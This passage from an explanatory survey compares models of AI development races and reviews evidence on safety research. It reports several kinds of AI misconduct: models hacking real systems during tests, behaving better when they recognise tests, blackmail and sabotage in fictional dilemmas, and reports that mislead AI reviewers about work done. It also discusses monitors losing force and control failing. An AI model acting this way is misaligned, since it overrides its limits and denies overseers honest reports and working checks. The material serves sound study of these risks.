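By contrast, reducing the speed that a team loses by being careful always helps or makes no difference in the 2013 race, because it makes caution more attractive. Making a recklessly built system less deadly makes recklessness more attractive, although people might describe both changes as progress on safety.

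A developer's self-interest can also bring a launch forward. If safety progresses by 10 percent a year, the planner concerned with humanity's survival waits until the risk of launching a superintelligence falls to 0.9 percent. A government that sees a 1 percent yearly threat to its own survival launches when the risk is still 8.7 percent.

Now suppose a new safety technique cuts the risk from 12 to 8 percent. The government launches immediately instead of waiting about three years and launching at a risk of 8.7 percent, so the launch is slightly safer. The technique does harm only if those three years would have brought something better, such as an agreement to wait longer.

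### Cheaper computing power

Jensen and colleagues model what happens when a government or supplier changes the price of computing power. Each developer buys compute and divides it between safety and performance. The subsidies in the model apply to both uses, so they don't make safety cheaper relative to performance.

If a developer spends X_s units of compute on safety and X_p on performance, its performance is p = B·X_p^β, and its odds of avoiding disaster are

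A·X_s^α/p^θ.

Here α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute, while A and B set their overall levels. The parameter θ measures how much harder a system is to keep safe as its performance improves. If a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ).

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the odds of safety start at 3 to 1, a 75 percent chance. Doubling both kinds of spending raises that chance to 78 percent if θ is 0.5, but lowers it to 68 percent if θ is 2. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper compute makes disaster more likely when θ is above α/β. They checked this rule by solving the model for many combinations of values, but did not prove it.

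A moderate compute subsidy for only one developer may also make things worse by intensifying the race. A very large subsidy leaves the rivals unable to compete, so the favoured developer can be safe without losing the race. This last result assumes that better performance benefits the developer only by improving its chance of winning.

Subsidising the developer that is more worried about safety can also increase the danger, because its less careful rival may respond by cutting more corners than the subsidised developer can make up for. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising a developer that thinks safety is difficult reliably reduces the danger when its rival thinks safety is far easier, but can increase it when their views are closer.

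### Which conclusions hold in every representation?

Versions of two conclusions appear under all four representations: rivals can race even when they would all gain from shared restraint, and a smaller advantage for the winner weakens the race. The other conclusions in the table either depend on the representation or have not been tested in all four.

| Conclusion | Precautions cost speed | Fixed probability | Rising threshold | Stock of knowledge |
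|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals can race although all would gain from shared restraint | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A smaller advantage for the winner weakens the race | Yes | Yes | Yes, in Tan's model | Yes |
| A pause makes later development safer | Only if developers use it for precautions | No, unless the modeller assumes it | If it is long enough | Yes, if research produces knowledge |
| One developer can remove most of the risk alone | Sometimes | No | Only until a racing rival takes the lead | Not among equal labs |
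| Detecting cheating quickly helps to sustain restraint | Not tested in the one-shot race | Yes | Yes, at intermediate hazards | Yes, while inspections are affordable |
| More rivals mean more danger | Usually | Not tested | Not tested | Yes, in Gan's cases |
| Making AI less dangerous lowers the total risk | Not always | Not always | Not always | Yes in Gan's main case, but faster development offsets part of the gain |

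## What evidence could show which representation is right?

Gan points out that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard. But companies publish test scores, incident reports and figures on their use of computing power, all of which are relevant to several of the models' disputed assumptions.

### What would a measurement need?

A direct measurement would compare two AI systems with the same capabilities and the same users, when only one has benefited from a known amount of safety research. If Gan's productivity figure is right, the system that benefited from a year of research should have 36 percent of the other's hazard.

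To test the predictions in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, researchers would need data on research compute, customers' use of compute and progress in capabilities, most of which companies could take from their own records. They would also need to know how much particular safety work reduces the assessed hazard, which no company's records contain.

Waiting for disasters would provide very little evidence. If three companies each have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each month, the chance of a year without one is 70 percent. If research has halved each company's risk, the chance is 84 percent. A year without disaster therefore multiplies the odds that the research worked by only 1.2.

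Smaller incidents are more common but have mixed causes. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. An outside evaluator had mistakenly given the models internet access, and the tests deliberately omitted the models' usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these cases and a similar one at the UK's AI Security Institute partly to poor operational security, but also identifies two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better security could therefore reduce the number of incidents without making the models any less misaligned.

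Incident counts rise with use, so rates are more informative. Anthropic analysed over a billion decisions by its AI agents in August 2026. Its live monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. If that rate fell, the agents might be behaving better, or the monitor might be missing more.

Test scores have a similar problem, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research on the inner workings of AI models, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 percent on Anthropic's misalignment tests and had recognised that they were tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of tempting situations, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, it misbehaves in 5 percent of them. If it recognises 19 out of 20, it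 misbehaves in only 0.5 percent, although its behaviour outside the tests is no better.

### Does safety knowledge carry over?

In Gan's main scenario, everything researchers learn from today's models protects equally well against much stronger ones. A weaker requirement is that alignment training works in situations unlike those in the training.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this with fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Their experiments mostly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had finished the first stage of training before Anthropic published the dilemmas. The table shows results for Sonnet 4. Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes.

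| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person facing a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

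The last two kinds of training scored about the same, but the advice conversations produced the best-behaved model in a broader automated assessment. If hazard fell in proportion to the score, each would be worth about three years of research at Gan's productivity. The broader assessment shows they were not equally effective, so the score alone can't measure hazard.

Training a model on texts about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AIs also helped, reducing its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In related experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later training by trial and error.

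Other evidence is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) judges in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports on training a model with documents about either aligned or misaligned AI. The two kinds of document led to similar alignment scores in realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour.

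Kutasov and colleagues also found that training directly on the test situations did little for behaviour elsewhere. But their results differ from OpenAI's on whether documents help. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, any of which could explain the difference. Good generalisation is possible, but a developer can't count on it.

Getting safety methods to carry over to stronger models is even harder. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models used ordinary conversations, which had been enough for chatbots but left gaps once the models could use software tools. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that read a model's reasoning therefore offer less protection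 against newer models.

Researchers could measure this kind of loss by applying the same safety method to successive models. Suppose a method removes 80 percent of failures in one model and 55 percent in a stronger one. In Gan's units, where a value of 0.69 halves the danger, the method's value falls by half, from 1.61 to 0.80. Gan tests a loss of this size over the whole takeoff period.

### Can AI do the safety research?

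In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations. For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods and trying them on a small model. Each attempt took about half an hour of training on one chip. A separate program scored the results and kept one test hidden from the agents.

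The leading method improved the hidden test score for all ten failures. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers proposed ideas for seven of the failures. The AI agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the highest-scoring of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. Their results show that AI can search quickly for fixes once people have built good tests, but agents that worked on only one test didn't find methods that generalised.

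AI also does a growing share of ordinary research at AI companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking this share, the oversight of agents, and the use of compute. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work without people.

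IT之家 reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did the work, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. The automation estimate therefore depends on Claude's judgment of its own role. It also covers AI research in general, so it doesn't show whether AI helps safety research as much as capability research.

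That difference matters a lot in Gan's equations. The table assumes that AI speeds up the two kinds of research by the amounts shown throughout the takeoff period and that nothing else changes.

| Speed of capability research | Speed of safety research | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 75% |
| Doubled | Doubled | 65% |
| Tripled | Doubled | 77% |
| Doubled | Normal | 87% |

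When both speeds double, developers reach each capability level in half the time, so they have no more safety knowledge at that level than before. The risk falls only because they spend less time with each dangerous system. If all the danger came from new steps in capability, the risk would stay at 75 percent.

AI may speed up safety research less than capability research because safety results are harder to check. Suppose AI makes research work ten times as fast if a test can score the results, and doesn't speed up the rest. If tests can score 95 percent of capability research but only 60 percent of safety research, capability research becomes almost seven times as fast and safety research only about twice as fast.

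Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes how AI systems sometimes write reports that convince AI reviewers that the systems achieved something they didn't. Occasionally this works even on a reviewer instructed to look for that exact kind of cheating. Attempts that cheat also tend to achieve less, so a reviewer's rating can be a poor guide to real progress. Chen and colleagues' experiment avoided much of this problem by using a separate program to do the scoring, but no such program exists for deciding whether a plan to align superintelligence would work.

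### Can safety research be separated from capability research?

A rule that reserves compute for safety research works less well if that research also makes models more capable. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares 13 versions of its model in which a regulator fixes the compute shares before knowing how safety research works. In the ten versions where safety research doesn't increase capability, the regulator's shares raise the chance of disaster by at most 0.15 percentage points compared with the best constant shares tested. In the other three, where it does, the difference can reach 5.9 points.

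If the regulator knew in advance whether spillovers existed, it could avoid that entire loss, but knowing whether safety research was unproductive wouldn't reduce it. This is because spillovers change how much a policy delays development and costs customers, so a regulator that knew about them could justify moving more compute into safety. Productivity still greatly affects the level of danger, but in this exercise it hardly changes which shares are best.

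The size of the spillovers in these calculations is an assumption. Chen and colleagues came close to measuring it in their experiment, because they rejected methods that clearly worsened a model's general abilities. Their results show that some fixes reduce performance only slightly. The same tests could show whether a safety method makes a model more capable, if researchers reported gains as well as losses. But the more important spillover may come from the tools, since a team of agents that searches for better safety training could presumably search for better capability training too.

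Accounts of compute use give a rough idea of how companies divide their effort. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and half in 2025, and about 60 percent of Anthropic's in 2025. Anthropic's 6 percent figure for safety is a share of research compute. If research uses 60 to 73 percent of the total, safety gets about 4 percent of all compute, close to the 5 percent Gan assumes.

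Anthropic says that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, so compute understates the effort that goes into safety research. Staff time would be a useful second measure, although many researchers presumably work on both safety and model training.

### Does time become safety?

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes three abilities that a civilisation needs to develop AI safely. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a development is. Capability restraint is the ability to hold back development when safety requires it.

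Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that restraint matters because safety progress takes time. Developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the next systems won't destroy humanity. AI can do much of the alignment work faster than people, but how much time it has still matters. Carlsmith especially favours "building the brakes", so that people can slow down if stronger evidence shows they need to.

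This argument doesn't require alignment to be hard, since someone who thinks a slowdown will probably be unnecessary can still want the option. But the value of slowing down depends on the other two abilities. If safety research makes no progress, the extra time doesn't help, as in the models with a fixed probability of disaster. If nobody can evaluate the risk, developers may resume too early or wait long after the danger has passed.

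Carlsmith is less confident about restraint in practice. Like Scott Alexander, Carlsmith expects hidden chips to become more useful as algorithms improve, because governments can't easily monitor algorithmic research. An agreement to stop is also easier to design than one that allows alignment research and a way to approve further steps, since joint safety evaluations might require countries to share secrets. Badly designed restraint could concentrate power, give authoritarian governments an advantage or provoke a backlash.

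*Teaching Claude Why* gives some evidence that time helps alignment research even without new models. Kutasov and colleagues found better methods mostly through repeated experiments on two existing models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and then applied them to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. But the problem they were fixing first became visible in the Claude 4 models, so a pause before those models existed would have given researchers less to study.

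A real pause would be a better test. If researchers who could study only existing models kept finding improvements at the same rate, extra time would be valuable even without new models. If they stopped finding any after a few months and started again with the next model, a long pause would help much less than Gan's equations suggest.

### How hard do researchers think alignment is?

Researchers disagree even about whether today's systems are aligned. Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models seemed fairly well aligned. Given the choice, Hubinger would probably have picked what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what an average person would want. Redwood Research took the opposite view of current models in the title of its post. Hubinger and Redwood are partly judging different things, because a model can have decent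 values on reflection and still exaggerate how much work it has done.

The optimists' best evidence is that researchers have found and reduced specific failures. Kutasov and colleagues expect their methods to keep working on future Claude models and think other companies can use similar ones. Chen and colleagues think automating research on well-understood failures may soon be practical. Amodei goes further in the essays on pacing, arguing that careful choices can make the risks very small.

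Pessimists mostly worry about systems that don't exist yet. The forum post *Returning to ARC* argues that monitoring and control will stop working once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen, but according to the post it could plausibly be before AI is broadly superhuman. Many methods depend on this same human ability, so they could all fail at about the same time.

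Many researchers hold both views. *Teaching Claude Why* calls the alignment of superintelligent models an unsolved problem, and Hubinger, who co-wrote it, remains very worried about future systems. The optimists have better evidence about current models, but this doesn't refute the pessimists' argument, because nobody has tested these methods on a system whose work people can't understand. The pessimists also can't show where the methods will fail.

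### Which observations would favour each representation?

Researchers could learn more by comparing several models of increasing capability. They could give a small team and a large team six months to reduce failures, and score both with secret tests that the models don't recognise.

| Observation | Representation it favours |
|---|---|
| Known precautions reduce failures immediately, at a predictable cost in speed | Precautions cost speed |
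| Failure rates stay the same whatever the teams do | Fixed probability |
| Methods work up to a certain capability and then fail together, and that limit rises equally for both teams | Rising threshold |
| The larger team reduces failures more, and its methods also work on the next model | Stock of knowledge |

Existing evidence supports parts of several rows. Anthropic says it has delayed releases so that safety measures could keep up, which resembles a precaution that slows development. The results in *Teaching Claude Why* look more like a growing stock of knowledge, since the researchers found better methods and reused them on later models. OpenAI's experiment with documents had almost no effect on realistic tests, but the failure of one method is weak evidence that the probability of disaster is fixed.

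Different failures may also need different representations. Research might steadily reduce sycophancy but make no difference to whether a very capable AI hides its intentions. The experiment also couldn't detect a threshold above the capabilities of the strongest existing model. Until developers crossed it, the results would look like a growing stock of knowledge.
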